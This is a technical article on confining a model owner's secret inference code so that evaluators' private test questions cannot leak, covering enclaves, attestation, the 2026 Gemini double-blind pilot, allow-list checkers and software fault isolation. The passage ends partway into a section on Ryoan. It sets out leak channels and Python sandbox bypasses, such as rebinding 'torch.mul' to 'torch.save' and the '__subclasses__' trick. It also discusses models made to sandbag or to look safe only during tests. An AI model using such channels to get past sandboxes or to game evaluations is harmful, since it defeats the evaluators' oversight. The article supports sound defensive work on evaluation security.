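# Sandboxes and information-flow control for a model owner's secret inference code

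## The problem of secret code that must read secret test questions

In computer security, confinement means letting a program read a secret while preventing it from passing that secret to anyone not entitled to it. Computer scientists first described the problem in the early 1970s, and it now arises again in AI testing. Companies that develop large AI models let outside organisations test them, and some of those organisations want to use questions the company has never seen. The company wants to keep the model and the software that runs it secret. Such a test needs a place where the company's software can read the questions, answer them and send nothing else out.

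In an evaluation, the owner is the company that holds the model. It supplies the weights (the billions of numbers that training produced) and the inference code (all the software that turns a question into an answer). The inference code consists of a server program, which runs on an ordinary processor, and GPU kernels, which are programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics processors. The evaluator is an outside party, perhaps a government institute or a non-profit, with a file of unpublished questions. The host is whoever operates the machines, and can be the owner itself. Nobody outside the owner has read the inference code, and the owner does not intend to let anyone read it.

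### What each side stands to lose

The evaluator's main fear is that its questions will end up in training data. If a model has trained on the questions, a high score no longer indicates how well it will do on new problems. Much of this leakage is accidental. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of the research literature in which 42% of the papers may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because researchers ran tests through services whose terms allowed training on user data. The survey counted 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of benchmark leakage in roughly half of the 31 models they tested.

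Deliberate use of the questions would be worse. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer who knew them could train a model to hide what it can do on those tasks, or to behave safely only on those tasks. Leaking some question sets would also be dangerous in itself. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) mentions tests of cybersecurity skill, whose contents may be relevant to national security.

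Bucknall and colleagues list the owner's secrets as the weights, the architecture (how many layers of what type, and how they connect), the sampling procedures that get better answers out of a trained model, and the details of its safeguards. The weights are data, so the owner can encrypt them until they are used. The architecture and sampling procedures are largely contained in the inference code, so a competitor who reads the code learns them.

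Bucknall and colleagues describe a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. The conflict over test questions is a little indirect, because the owner does not need to read them. But it wants to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds, and the easiest way to find out is to watch the evaluator work. There is also an argument for letting the owner see the test. After the evaluator ARC, now called METR, audited an Anthropic model, Anthropic wrote that it could have made the audit more effective had it known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues accept that secrecy has this drawback, but reply that the owner can instead give the evaluator more information about the model, which keeps the evaluator independent.

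Rival companies, or states checking an agreement on AI development, would face the same problem with less goodwill. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how developers and governments might demand credible evidence that others have limited high-risk work, without exposing anyone's weights. An inspecting state's test questions would reveal what it knows about, say, cyberweapons. The inspected state would regard its code as a strategic asset, and the machines would probably be on its territory.

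### Promises, intermediaries and borrowed weights

Most evaluators today send their questions through the owner's API, the interface through which customers' programs query the model, and rely on the owner's promise not to log them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, written by Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) for Google DeepMind, credits such contracts and zero-logging rules with having long kept outside test prompts confidential. This may well be true, but the evaluator cannot check it, and even an honest owner can let a stray log file slip into a training set. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, were worried enough about this to test OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and hold back the fully private set. A trusted third party could instead review the inference code and vouch for it, or run the whole test with access to both the code and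 the questions. But the two sides would have to agree on that party, the owner would have to show it the code it wants to hide, and the review would have to be repeated after each change to the code. Giving the evaluator the weights protects the questions best, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights unencrypted to protect a benchmark.

Two parties can also use cryptography to compute a result together without revealing their data to each other. Rajore and colleagues tested this on Llama2-7B, a small model by current standards. One test item took 12.3 seconds with their cryptographic protocol, about 230 times as long as the 0.054 seconds it took inside protected hardware. The full test of 5,153 items moved about 199,000 gigabytes of data between the parties, compared with 26 gigabytes with protected hardware. The protocol also assumes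 that everyone knows the model's architecture, which is one of this owner's secrets.

### What an enclave proves about code nobody has read

The protected hardware in that comparison is an enclave, an area whose memory the host cannot read. An enclave may hold one process or a whole virtual machine with its own operating system, which is called a confidential virtual machine. Trask and colleagues explain how enclaves work. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, the chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory, so a host who taps the memory finds only scrambled data.

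The chip uses its signing key for attestation, a signed report of which software the enclave has loaded. During start-up, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice any change to the file gives a different one. The chip signs the collected hashes. The evaluator checks the signature, checks that the report is fresh, and compares the hashes with the values it expects. If they match, it sends the questions, encrypted so that only this enclave can decrypt them.

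For public software, the evaluator can get the expected values by compiling the published source code and hashing the result. It can't do this with secret inference code because it has no source to compile. The hash lets it confirm that the enclave is running the same fixed program each time, but doesn't reveal what the program does. A program with a valid hash could answer each question faithfully and also send it to the owner. The hardware protects the evaluator's questions from the host, but not from the owner's program. Trask and colleagues raise this problem, noting that code the outside party cannot inspect might copy all of that party's data out of the enclave.

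Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) reaches the usual conclusion that all parties must be able to audit the enclave's source code. A data owner that cannot audit it has to trust the model owner. In the paper's proposed design, the enclave's code is a generic loader that contains no secrets, and everything proprietary arrives as encrypted data. This works if the model owner is willing to run its model on public code. In the 2026 pilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewriting the model to run without proprietary components required too much engineering for the project, and the evaluator went ahead with code it could not fully inspect.

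Enclaves also have weaknesses unrelated to secret code. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that they typically give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and that attestations from a data centre under a hostile state's control are unlikely to suffice alone. These weaknesses matter less between two companies with a cloud provider in the middle than they would between two governments.

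### Lampson's confinement problem

Butler Lampson described the general form of the evaluator's problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer calls a service, which may be a proprietary program that the customer is not allowed to examine. Even if the service can access only the data it was given, it can harm the customer by failing to perform as advertised or by leaking the customer's data to the service's owner. Lampson wanted technical safeguards against leaks because, unlike poor work, which produces wrong outputs, they generally leave no evidence.

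He listed the leaks he could think of. A service with memory can store the data and hand it over when its owner next calls it. It can write to a file in the owner's directory, put the data in a temporary file that the owner is allowed to open, or send a message to one of the owner's running programs. It can encode data in the bill. It can also leak data through files that it may only read, because many systems refuse to let one program write to a file while another is reading it. The service opens and closes such a file while a program outside keeps trying to write to it, and each success or refusal conveys one bit. With two more files serving as clocks, the two programs can transmit a steady stream of bits. The service can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine can read the pattern from how fast its own work runs.

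Lampson sorted these into three kinds of channel. *Storage* channels are places the operating system maintains, where the service can write something that an unconfined program can read; the file-lock trick belongs here, because the lock itself is a stored bit. *Legitimate* channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. *Covert* channels were never meant to carry information at all, and the load on the machine is his example. (Many later writers use "covert channel" more broadly and include storage.)

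Lampson's remedies follow the same division. A confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next. If it calls another program, that program must also be confined, or the customer must trust it. Total isolation, with no calls to anything, would be sufficient but impractical. For legitimate and covert channels, he proposed *masking*: the customer decides in advance what outsiders will see, including the bill and the apparent running time, and the operating system forces the program to match, slowing it down if necessary. If this is too inefficient, the customer can settle for a limit on how much leaks. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, and he offered his list as a plausibility argument.

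His note also explains why one might hope to confine code without reading it. Confinement constrains a program's surroundings while it runs, so the same program can be free on one machine and confined on another. The evaluator can therefore review the sandbox instead of the inference code. The sandbox is the environment that limits which memory, files, devices and connections the code can reach. It contains none of the owner's secrets, so its developers can publish it. The sandbox then belongs to the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must all work correctly for the guarantee to hold, and the inference code no longer does.

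### The exits from an inference server

A modern inference server has more ways out than Lampson's time-shared computer had, though they still fit his categories.

| Exit | What hostile inference code could do | Lampson's kind |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Open a connection to the owner, or hide text in an address lookup | Storage |
| Disk | Write the questions to a file that someone collects later | Storage |
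| Logs and crash dumps | Print a question in an error message, or crash so that the system saves its memory | Storage |
| Shared memory | Leave bytes in a region that the host or another program reads | Storage |
| GPU memory and links | Leave data for the next program on the GPU, or send it to a neighbouring GPU | Storage |
| State kept between requests | Remember a question and repeat it when the owner sends a query | Storage |
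| Timing and size of outputs | Delay or lengthen an answer according to a question's content | Covert |
| The outputs themselves | Choose words in an answer that encode an earlier question | Legitimate |

An enclave restricts the inference code's network access but does not remove it. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the enclave can communicate only through one predefined tunnel to programs on the host, which relay encrypted weights, keys, questions and answers. The code can therefore always send data to the host, and if the model owner is the host, the owner receives it. Disk encryption has a similar gap. It protects data from a host who steals the drive, but does little if code inside the enclave writes the data with a key the owner knows.

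Logs and crash dumps are hard to forbid because engineers need them. Lampson said that forbidding temporary files would unreasonably restrict what a program can compute, and an owner whose server fails halfway through a test will make much the same argument about error messages. A host could turn off all such reports, but it would then never learn why the run failed.

The dangers on the GPU are less familiar. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that memory dumps and performance counters, used for debugging and measurement, could carry data past the protected boundary, and that an accelerator in confidential mode has to disable them. Their paper does not cover the links between accelerators, such as NVLink and InfiniBand. A model too large for one GPU depends on those links, so its evaluator has to account for them.

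State kept between requests can leak information even if the code isn't malicious. Many servers store the processed form of recent prompts so that a repeated prompt needs less work. Anyone who later sends the same prompt and gets a quick reply can infer that somebody sent it before. Trask and colleagues plan to shut the enclave down after the evaluation, so that nobody can query it later. During the evaluation, however, the code still processes one question after another, and if it stores them, it can spread one question's text over a hundred later answers.

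Secret code can leak information through its answers and their timing, and no sandbox can block these channels completely because an evaluation needs answers. How much leaks depends on who receives the answers. If only the evaluator can decrypt them, the owner can't learn anything from coded wording until the evaluator publishes some transcripts. The host can still record the size of each encrypted packet and when it leaves. Masking, in Lampson's sense, would require sending every answer at the same length and on a fixed schedule. Under any looser rule, size and timing could still leak a countable number of bits.

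### Who may open the data, and where it may go next

Attestation, encryption and passwords are forms of access control, which determines who may open the data. An evaluator who releases a decryption key only to an enclave with the right hash is using a very strict form of it. But once the inference code has opened the questions, access control doesn't limit where the data may go. Information-flow control does this by following the data, and anything computed from it, through the system. One family of systems does so by attaching labels to data and programs.

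Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, make this distinction, observing that access control and encryption do not directly enforce rules about information flow. The rule they have in mind is end-to-end: an attacker who observes the system's output should be unable to infer the secret input. Its strict form is noninterference. Let $w$ stand for everything the owner brings, let $q$ stand for the evaluator's questions, and let $\mathrm{Obs}(w,q)$ be everything that the owner and the host can observe during and after the run. Noninterference then requires

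$$\mathrm{Obs}(w,q_1)=\mathrm{Obs}(w,q_2)\quad\text{for all } w,\ q_1,\ q_2.$$

The equation means that the owner would notice no difference if the evaluator swapped its questions for any others. If the program makes random choices, as language models do when they pick words, the two sides must have the same probability distribution. Because $w$ includes the inference code, "for all $w$" requires the equation to hold for every program the owner could write, even the most malicious.

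Noninterference also depends on what counts as an observation. Suppose the owner can see only how long the test takes, and one set of questions takes 40 minutes while another takes 41. The system violates noninterference. It would satisfy the equation if every run lasted exactly an hour, but it would also appear to satisfy it if the analyst left time out of $\mathrm{Obs}$. A claim of noninterference is therefore reliable only if $\mathrm{Obs}$ includes everything the owner can observe.

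Strict noninterference is also too strict for most evaluations. If the owner learns the final score, noninterference fails, because the score depends on the questions. Designers usually handle this with a declassifier, a trusted component that may release certain agreed data, and require that nothing else the owner sees depend on the questions. This exception needs care in an evaluation of secret code, because the inference code produces the answers that are scored and so can influence what the declassifier releases.

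### What confinement leaves unproved

Perfect confinement would protect the questions, but it would not show that the inference code is any good, that its answers are honest, or that customers get the same model. To establish those things, somebody has to verify the code by reading it, testing it or proving theorems about it, and confinement is attractive because it avoids that step.

Lampson thought the customer of a bad service could at least complain about its wrong outputs. An evaluator is worse off because it runs the test without knowing how the model will perform, so a weak answer looks the same whether the model is weak, the owner has substituted a weaker model, or the code deliberately holds back. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions affair, in which software used the steering wheel's position, the speed and other readings to infer that a car was undergoing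 an official test, then changed how the emission controls worked. They add that an AI developer would hardly need such detection, since it usually knows when a test is taking place. Keeping the questions secret stops the owner from training on them, but the owner can still write code that makes the model look harmless during the test.

The hash does not show the evaluator how the code behaves, but it could show whether the tested code is the same as the deployed code. If the owner also ran its commercial service in enclaves and published their attestations, anyone could compare the hashes without reading the code. The weights would need a separate fingerprint. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proof of which model version is running as technically tractable with current methods, and reports that Anthropic has committed to a prototype that would tie each output to a specific set of weights. Even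 if the hashes matched, the code could still check where it is running before it answers.

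## The 2026 double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

In August 2026 Google and four partner organisations announced that they had tested a proprietary Gemini model on secret questions inside an enclave. They called the test double-blind because the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions. They said it was the first such test of a model of that class. They also proposed a way to handle the owner's secret code, a problem that earlier work had mostly avoided.

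### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, rehearsed the procedure in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the set-up, which used nothing secret. GPT-2, an old and openly available model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology data set, stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and combined an AMD processor that encrypts its memory with an NVIDIA H100, the first GPU to support this kind of protection.

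Each organisation ran its own server with PySyft, OpenMined's framework for computing on data that someone else holds. Each server held the organisation's real asset and a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher could write evaluation code against the mocks without accessing either real asset. Both organisations then read all the code and signed it. The enclave collected the model and the questions through encrypted channels, ran the code, returned the results to the researcher and shut down.

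With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest writing and approving the computation. Trask and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether two organisations could agree on a computation in this way, and they could. The rehearsal did not test secret code, since both sides had reviewed everything and GPT-2's architecture was visible. The team left hiding architectures to future work. It also warned that in a larger cluster, the timing of traffic between GPUs could reveal proprietary model details.

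### Two evaluations of one model

The 2026 pilots used real secrets on both sides. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of the smaller models in its Gemini family. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model first, with questions from the benchmarking organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. Most of the published detail is about AVERI's test.

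AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists over 24,000 prompts per language, including 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones. The pilot used a selection from a reserve set that no model had processed. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, violent crime, hate speech and self-harm. MLCommons had withheld the reserve prompts from most members of its own working groups, including those who defined the hazards.

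AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's outputs and had its own staff grade them, instead of using a set of tuned grading models as AILuminate normally does. A message hidden in the wording of an answer would therefore have reached only AVERI. In their 2026 technical report, Trask and colleagues give neither the scores nor the number of prompts, so the pilots are evidence about the procedure but not about the model's safety.

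The test ran in a confidential virtual machine on Google Cloud's Confidential Space. An Intel processor encrypted the main memory, and a single NVIDIA H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory ran the model. The attested software included PySyft 0.10, Google's Gemini runtime libraries and NVIDIA's attestation kit. Google's model server received prompts and returned answers through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine without a network.

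Trask and colleagues set out the general procedure in seven steps:

1. The owner gathers its weights and inference code, the evaluator gathers its questions and evaluation code, and the two agree to work together.
2. One of them launches the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
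4. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each can upload a mock model or benchmark for the other to develop against. A standard interface makes this unnecessary.
5. Each side uploads its private assets and its code, with parts blacked out if it wishes.
6. Each side receives the other's redacted code and a certificate about the hidden parts. It then decides whether to approve.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one side or to both, as they agreed when they submitted the code.

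The evaluator's questions enter the enclave in step 5, before the evaluator approves the owner's code in step 6, so PySyft has to make sure that no code runs early. What the code can do after both sides approve it also matters. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), a security advisory, reports that PySyft 0.9.5 and earlier ran approved functions inside the server's own process, without proper isolation or checks for dangerous operations such as file access. The pilots used a later version that the advisory does not list, but the advisory shows how much the older design depended on a person reading the code. OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* likewise describes the software's rules on inputs and outputs as working together with manual review, so a reviewer who cannot see the code needs some substitute for reading it.

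### Redacted code and an allow-list

Trask and colleagues begin with a case in which no code is secret. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both read a short public program that compares two numbers, check that an enclave is running it, and send in their balances. An AI evaluation differs because the model owner's code contains trade secrets.

Their solution relies on how programs are built. A program consists of functions, which consist of smaller functions, down to operations so elementary that they contain no secrets, such as multiplying two matrices. A company wants to hide which operations it uses and in what order. The argument is that if none of the elementary operations sends data out of the enclave, then a hidden sequence of them doesn't either.

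To use this idea, the owner writes its inference code with a public library such as PyTorch or JAX. The two sides agree on an allow-list of library functions that only compute locally, such as adding two tensors (grids of numbers). The list would exclude functions that do anything else, such as starting a network server. The owner uploads its code and marks the passages it wants to hide. A checker called syft-restrict then certifies that these passages call only functions on the list. The checker must run inside the attested enclave, because otherwise the evaluator would have no reason to believe the certificate.

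Here is an invented example in the style of PyTorch. Suppose the owner has found a better way to filter the numbers that pass through one layer of its model, and has written this:

```python
def layer(x, w1, w2, g):
    h = torch.matmul(x, w1)
    s = torch.sigmoid(torch.mul(h, g))
    h = torch.mul(h, s)
    return torch.matmul(h, w2)
```

The evaluator receives this:

```python
def layer(x, w1, w2, g):
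    h = torch.matmul(x, w1)
    # two lines hidden: every call is on the allow-list
    return torch.matmul(h, w2)
```

The evaluator learns that the layer multiplies its input by one set of weights, does something to the result, and multiplies by another set. It doesn't learn what the middle step does, but it knows that the step uses only functions on the list. If the owner had hidden the line `torch.save(h, "/shared/h.pt")`, which writes the numbers to a file, the checker would not have certified the code, because `torch.save` would not be on the list.

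This works best for an owner that is willing to show most of its code. If the owner redacted all of it, the evaluator would have only the certificate to rely on.

Trask and colleagues also let the evaluator redact its own code, using a list of functions that neither contact the network nor leak the owner's secrets. It is harder to see how such a list could work, because whether a function leaks a secret often depends on what the program passes to it. The same function can return a table of scores or a matrix of model weights, so the owner would also need to limit the results.

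### When harmless calls add up to a harmless program

The argument for the allow-list is really a short proof by induction. Let $s$ be the state of the machine, and let $E(s)$ be the part of it that outsiders can observe. Suppose every function $f$ on the list leaves that part alone, so that $E(f(s))=E(s)$ for every state $s$. Then a program that runs any sequence of listed functions leaves it alone too:

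$$E(f_n(\dots f_2(f_1(s))\dots))=E(s).$$

The proof is valid and does not depend on which functions the owner chose. The hard part is making a real program satisfy the proof's assumptions.

To begin with, the program must actually run the functions that its text appears to call. Python looks functions up by name while the program is running, and a program can change what a name refers to. Consider these two hidden lines:

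```python
torch.mul = torch.save
torch.mul(h, "/shared/h.pt")
```

The first line contains no call, and the second calls a function whose name is on the list. Together they write the numbers to a file. A checker could forbid the first line, but the owner could write `getattr(torch, "sa" + "ve")`, which assembles the forbidden name from two pieces. A reliable checker has to reject every line whose effect it can't determine in advance. Such a checker is possible, but the owner would have to write its secret passages in a small, rigid subset of Python.

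Hidden code must also not use native extensions, which are modules of compiled machine code that Python can call. Machine code can access memory and call the operating system directly, and a tool that reads Python source can find only the module's name. PyTorch does most of its work in native code, but that code is public. If the owner compiled the module, the evaluator can't tell what it does.

The public library must also be correct for every input a hostile program might give it. A multiplication routine that doesn't check the size of its inputs might write beyond its assigned memory. Some functions also do more than their names suggest. PyTorch's `torch.load` reads tensors from a file, but until version 2.6 its default settings allowed it to run code hidden in that file. Whoever writes the allow-list has to know about such behavior, particularly since the owner supplies the weight files.

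Even a perfect library would leave covert channels open, because every function takes time and outsiders may be able to measure it. Hidden code could signal that a question mentions anthrax by repeating a permitted multiplication a thousand times. The proof therefore covers files, messages and connections at most, and an evaluator concerned about timing needs a separate defence.

### Restricting Python from within

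Programmers have often tried to confine Python code with rules enforced inside Python itself, with poor results. The guard and the hidden code share one interpreter and many of the same objects. Each value links to its class, each class links to its parent classes, and a parent can list the classes derived from it. The expression `().__class__.__base__.__subclasses__()` starts from an empty pair of brackets and returns a long list of the classes loaded in the program, some of which may be able to open files or start other programs. Removing Python's usual command for opening files therefore does not remove the ability to open them. Python's standard library once included a restricted mode of this kind, `rexec`, but its developers disabled it in version 2.3 because it had security holes they could not readily fix.

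An allow-list is better than a list of forbidden functions because it also excludes tricks that nobody has thought of yet. A strict checker would reject the expression above because `__subclasses__` is not on the list. Apache Groovy's *SecureASTCustomizer* documents a similar tool for Groovy, another dynamic language, that restricts which methods and imports a program may use. But the documentation describes the tool as "not a sandbox and not a security boundary", and adds that it cannot constrain what permitted code does at run time and that whoever writes the code can work around it.

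Some tools check the program while it runs. *safepython*, part of the Python package safepyrun, intercepts every attribute lookup and checks functions against a list before allowing their use. This handles names that a program assembles from pieces, but it requires checking at every step. According to *safepyrun 0.2.11*, calls to native extensions generally need separate registration. If a user chooses to trust a whole package, its functions may do things that the tool would otherwise forbid.

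None of this proves that syft-restrict is unsound. Trask and colleagues describe what the tool certifies but not how it decides which function a name refers to, and the value of the certificate depends on that. It might be safer not to check Python at all. JAX can trace a function and record its tensor operations as a simple list, with no names to reassign and no attributes to look up. The enclave could check that list and run it without ever running the owner's Python. The technical report's future plans include a related idea, "deferred execution" software that would hide a model's architecture. But an operation the owner wrote itself would appear in the list as a single entry with unknown contents, which was roughly the problem with Gemini.

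### The code that nobody outside Google could check

Trask and colleagues report that they could not inspect or allow-list all of the code in the 2026 test. To do so, they would have had to run Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with only the layers found in open-source libraries. They judged that replacing Google's proprietary implementations was too large an engineering task for the project. They told AVERI about this limitation, and AVERI accepted the set-up.

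This gap is more serious than its place in the report's closing discussion might suggest. The induction fails if even one function in the sequence is unknown. The Gemini libraries had to process the questions, or numbers computed from them, to answer. If an uninspected function was ordinary native code, it could probably also read other data in the same process. Checking the remaining functions would reduce the code AVERI had to take on trust, but would not establish that the questions stayed inside. The report doesn't say how much of the code was proprietary, or which parts.

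AVERI still had the usual protections of an enclave: encrypted memory and a hash that identified the Gemini libraries. Google's server exchanged prompts and answers through sockets inside the machine, so it didn't need a network connection for this. However, a program that uses such sockets can still open a network connection, and the report describes no sandbox that would have stopped the Gemini software from opening one. To prevent such connections, AVERI seems to have relied on the enclave's general configuration and Google's good faith.

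The gap is more than unfinished engineering, because the whole scheme assumes that a program's elementary operations contain no secrets. Companies that serve large models have strong reasons to write their own elementary operations, especially GPU kernels that combine several steps to save time, and they often keep these secret. Google could in principle replace its versions with public ones for the test, but the model would probably run more slowly, and AVERI would be testing different software from what customers use.

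Whether AVERI was right to accept depends on which leak it feared most. The enclave kept the prompts away from whatever logging Google's ordinary API servers do, which is a real improvement if the main worry is that prompts will end up in training data by accident. The missing inspection still matters a little in that case, because a reviewer would look for forgotten logging code in the Gemini libraries. The pilots offer much less protection against an owner that wants to steal the questions. AVERI presumably thought Google was unlikely to sabotage its own demonstration, which is a sensible judgement but not a technical guarantee.

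### Google as owner, host and verifier

According to Trask and colleagues, a cloud provider could still break an enclave's protection, but only by colluding with the chip manufacturer. This is normally reassuring, because a cloud provider has little to gain from spying on its customers. In the 2026 test, however, the cloud provider was Google, the company from which AVERI wanted to protect its questions. Google also owned the model and wrote the uninspected code.

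Google also had a part in the attestation. The technical report sets a high standard for attestation in enclaves. Anyone should be able to compile every layer of deployment-specific software from public source and obtain an identical file, and each participant should check the attestation without trusting a central service. The pilots met neither condition. The operating system in Confidential Space has public source code, Google publishes the expected hashes, and an external party has validated the build process. But that process takes private signing keys as inputs, so an evaluator who compiles the same source cannot reproduce the same file and has to accept the published hash.

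The pilots also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report, which the team acknowledges requires more trust in Google. In principle, a dishonest verification service could approve an enclave running something else, without help from Intel or NVIDIA. Trask and colleagues intend to revisit these points. Some of this would be easy to change. In the 2024 rehearsal, they noted that anyone could run the attestation service, provided the parties trusted whoever did. Using a different cloud provider would separate the model's owner from the host, but Google would then have to put Gemini's weights on another company's machines.

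The technical report also overstates what attestation can detect when it speculates that if a model tried to alter its own weights or sandbox, the hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt. The hashes it describes record each layer of software as it loads, so a later change would not alter them. The report also warns that an administrator who could log in might change the code after the enclave had issued its signed hash.

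### The claims of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, Isaac and colleagues announced the pilots on Google DeepMind's website. They wrote that Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts, and that Confidential Space allows cryptographic verification that both sides' assets stay private. OpenMined wrote that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses, and credited this to how PySyft coordinates the enclave's guarantees. Neither announcement mentions the uninspected code, though both refer readers to the technical report. The participants wrote that report themselves, and half of its 30 authors list Google as an affiliation.

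| Claim | What the technical report supports |
|---|---|
| Google could not see the prompts | Encryption protected the prompts in memory, but nobody outside Google had checked all the code that processed them |
| Cryptography can verify that the prompts stayed private | Signatures identify the loaded software; Google's services verified them, and outsiders cannot rebuild the operating system |
| This was the first double-blind test of a proprietary, frontier-class model | Both sides used real secrets, unlike in 2024, but on a machine with one GPU; the team has yet to extend the method to the clusters that larger models need |
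| The enclave adds less than 5% to the computing cost | The figure comes from NVIDIA, and the pilot team reports no measurement of its own |

These accounts contain no sign that Google saw the prompts, but the claim that it *could not* see them depends on trusting the uninspected code. It would be more exact to say that the prompts were encrypted to keep anyone examining the machine from reading them, and that AVERI trusted part of Google's software not to send them out.

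The overhead figure needs a similar qualification. It comes from a 2023 article on the technical blog of NVIDIA, which makes the GPU. The figure may well be accurate for the hardware, but it doesn't include the overhead of confining the inference code, which the pilots did not attempt. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a greater obstacle than computational overhead. The only timing either team has published for that work is the 28-minute call in 2024, when the model was GPT-2 and both sides could read every line.

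## Ryoan and Chiron, sandboxes inside hardware enclaves

AVERI had an enclave for its test of Gemini, but no sandbox inside it to confine the code that nobody outside Google could check. *Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016), from the University of Texas at Austin, had combined the two ten years earlier. It considers a user who sends private data to a company's secret program, which runs on machines that the user doesn't control and that the company may own. The program inside the enclave can then work with the operating system outside it, by reading the data and sending signals that the operating system watches for. An evaluator is in the same position when the model owner also runs the machines.

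Ryoan seems to be the first full design for this situation. Earlier systems such as Haven and SCONE used enclaves to protect a program from its host, but the user had to trust the program. Operating systems that track labels could confine an untrusted program, but the user had to trust whoever ran the operating system. With Ryoan, the user trusts the processor and Ryoan's own code, which users can audit, and doesn't need to trust or read the company's program, which Hunt and colleagues call a module. They don't promise that the module will do its job well or run at all.

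### Software fault isolation

Ryoan uses Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which turn part of an ordinary process's memory into an enclave. Code inside the enclave can still write to the rest of the process's memory, where the host can see it, and can ask the operating system to open files and connections. A hostile module could leak data either way. An operating system would normally confine a program by giving it a separate memory space, but here the adversary controls the operating system, so the sandbox has to confine the module from inside the same enclave.

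Hunt and colleagues adapted Native Client for this purpose. Yee, Sehr and colleagues built it at Google (*Native Client*, 2009) so that web pages could run fast compiled code without endangering the browser. It relies on software fault isolation, which rewrites or checks machine code so that it cannot access memory outside its own region. A special compiler inserts protective instructions, and a verifier checks for them before the program starts. If the company tampers with the compiler's output, the verifier rejects the program, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

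Google's *NaCl SFI model on x86-64 systems* lists the instructions that a program must use to write to memory. Slightly simplified, they look like this:

```asm
mov %edi, %edi           # clear the upper half of rdi
mov %eax, (%r15,%rdi)    # write eax to the address r15 + rdi
```

Here `r15` and `rdi` are registers, small storage slots in the processor that hold 64 bits each. `r15` holds the address at which the module's region starts. That address is always a multiple of $2^{32}$, and the module can never change it. `rdi` holds a number of the module's choosing. The first instruction copies the lower 32 bits of `rdi` onto themselves, which would be pointless except that the processor also sets the upper 32 bits to zero. If the region starts at $b$ and the module chose the number $a$, the second instruction writes to the address

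$$b + (a \bmod 2^{32}),$$

which always lies within the 4 gigabytes that start at $b$.

Suppose the region starts at hexadecimal address 500000000 and the module wants to write to 912345678, which the host can read. It puts the difference, 412345678, into `rdi`. The first instruction truncates this to 12345678, so the write lands at 512345678, inside the module's own region. The module damages its own data without revealing anything to the host. Real programs can also multiply `rdi` by up to 8 and add a constant, so Native Client surrounds the region with large ranges of unusable addresses that catch any overshoot.

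Native Client prevents a module from skipping the first instruction by jumping straight to the second. It divides the code into 32-byte bundles and requires the two instructions to be in the same bundle. Before a module jumps to an address it has calculated, it must round that address down to a multiple of 32, so the jump can land only at the start of a bundle. This also stops a module from jumping into the middle of a long instruction, where the processor might read the remaining bytes as a different, forbidden instruction. The verifier accepts only instructions on an allow-list, which leaves out those that call the operating system directly.

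A machine instruction always means the same thing as long as the program can't alter its own code, unlike the Python names on the Gemini pilot's allow-list. Ryoan forbids modules to generate code after loading. The verifier can also check compiled libraries, which syft-restrict can't inspect. An owner could therefore keep all its source code to itself, but it would have to recompile its libraries with the special compiler and rewrite any handwritten machine code that broke the rules.

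In *Adapting Software Fault Isolation to Contemporary CPU Architectures*, Sehr, Muth and colleagues found that the protective instructions slowed programs by less than 7% on average on the type of processor that Ryoan uses. The verifier must also be correct, but its details are easy to get wrong on this type of processor. *Rocksalt* was therefore developed as a replacement, with most of its checks derived from a formal model of the processor's instructions.

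### One email through Ryoan

One of Hunt and colleagues' test applications scans email for viruses, using the open-source scanner ClamAV as a stand-in for a company's secret program.

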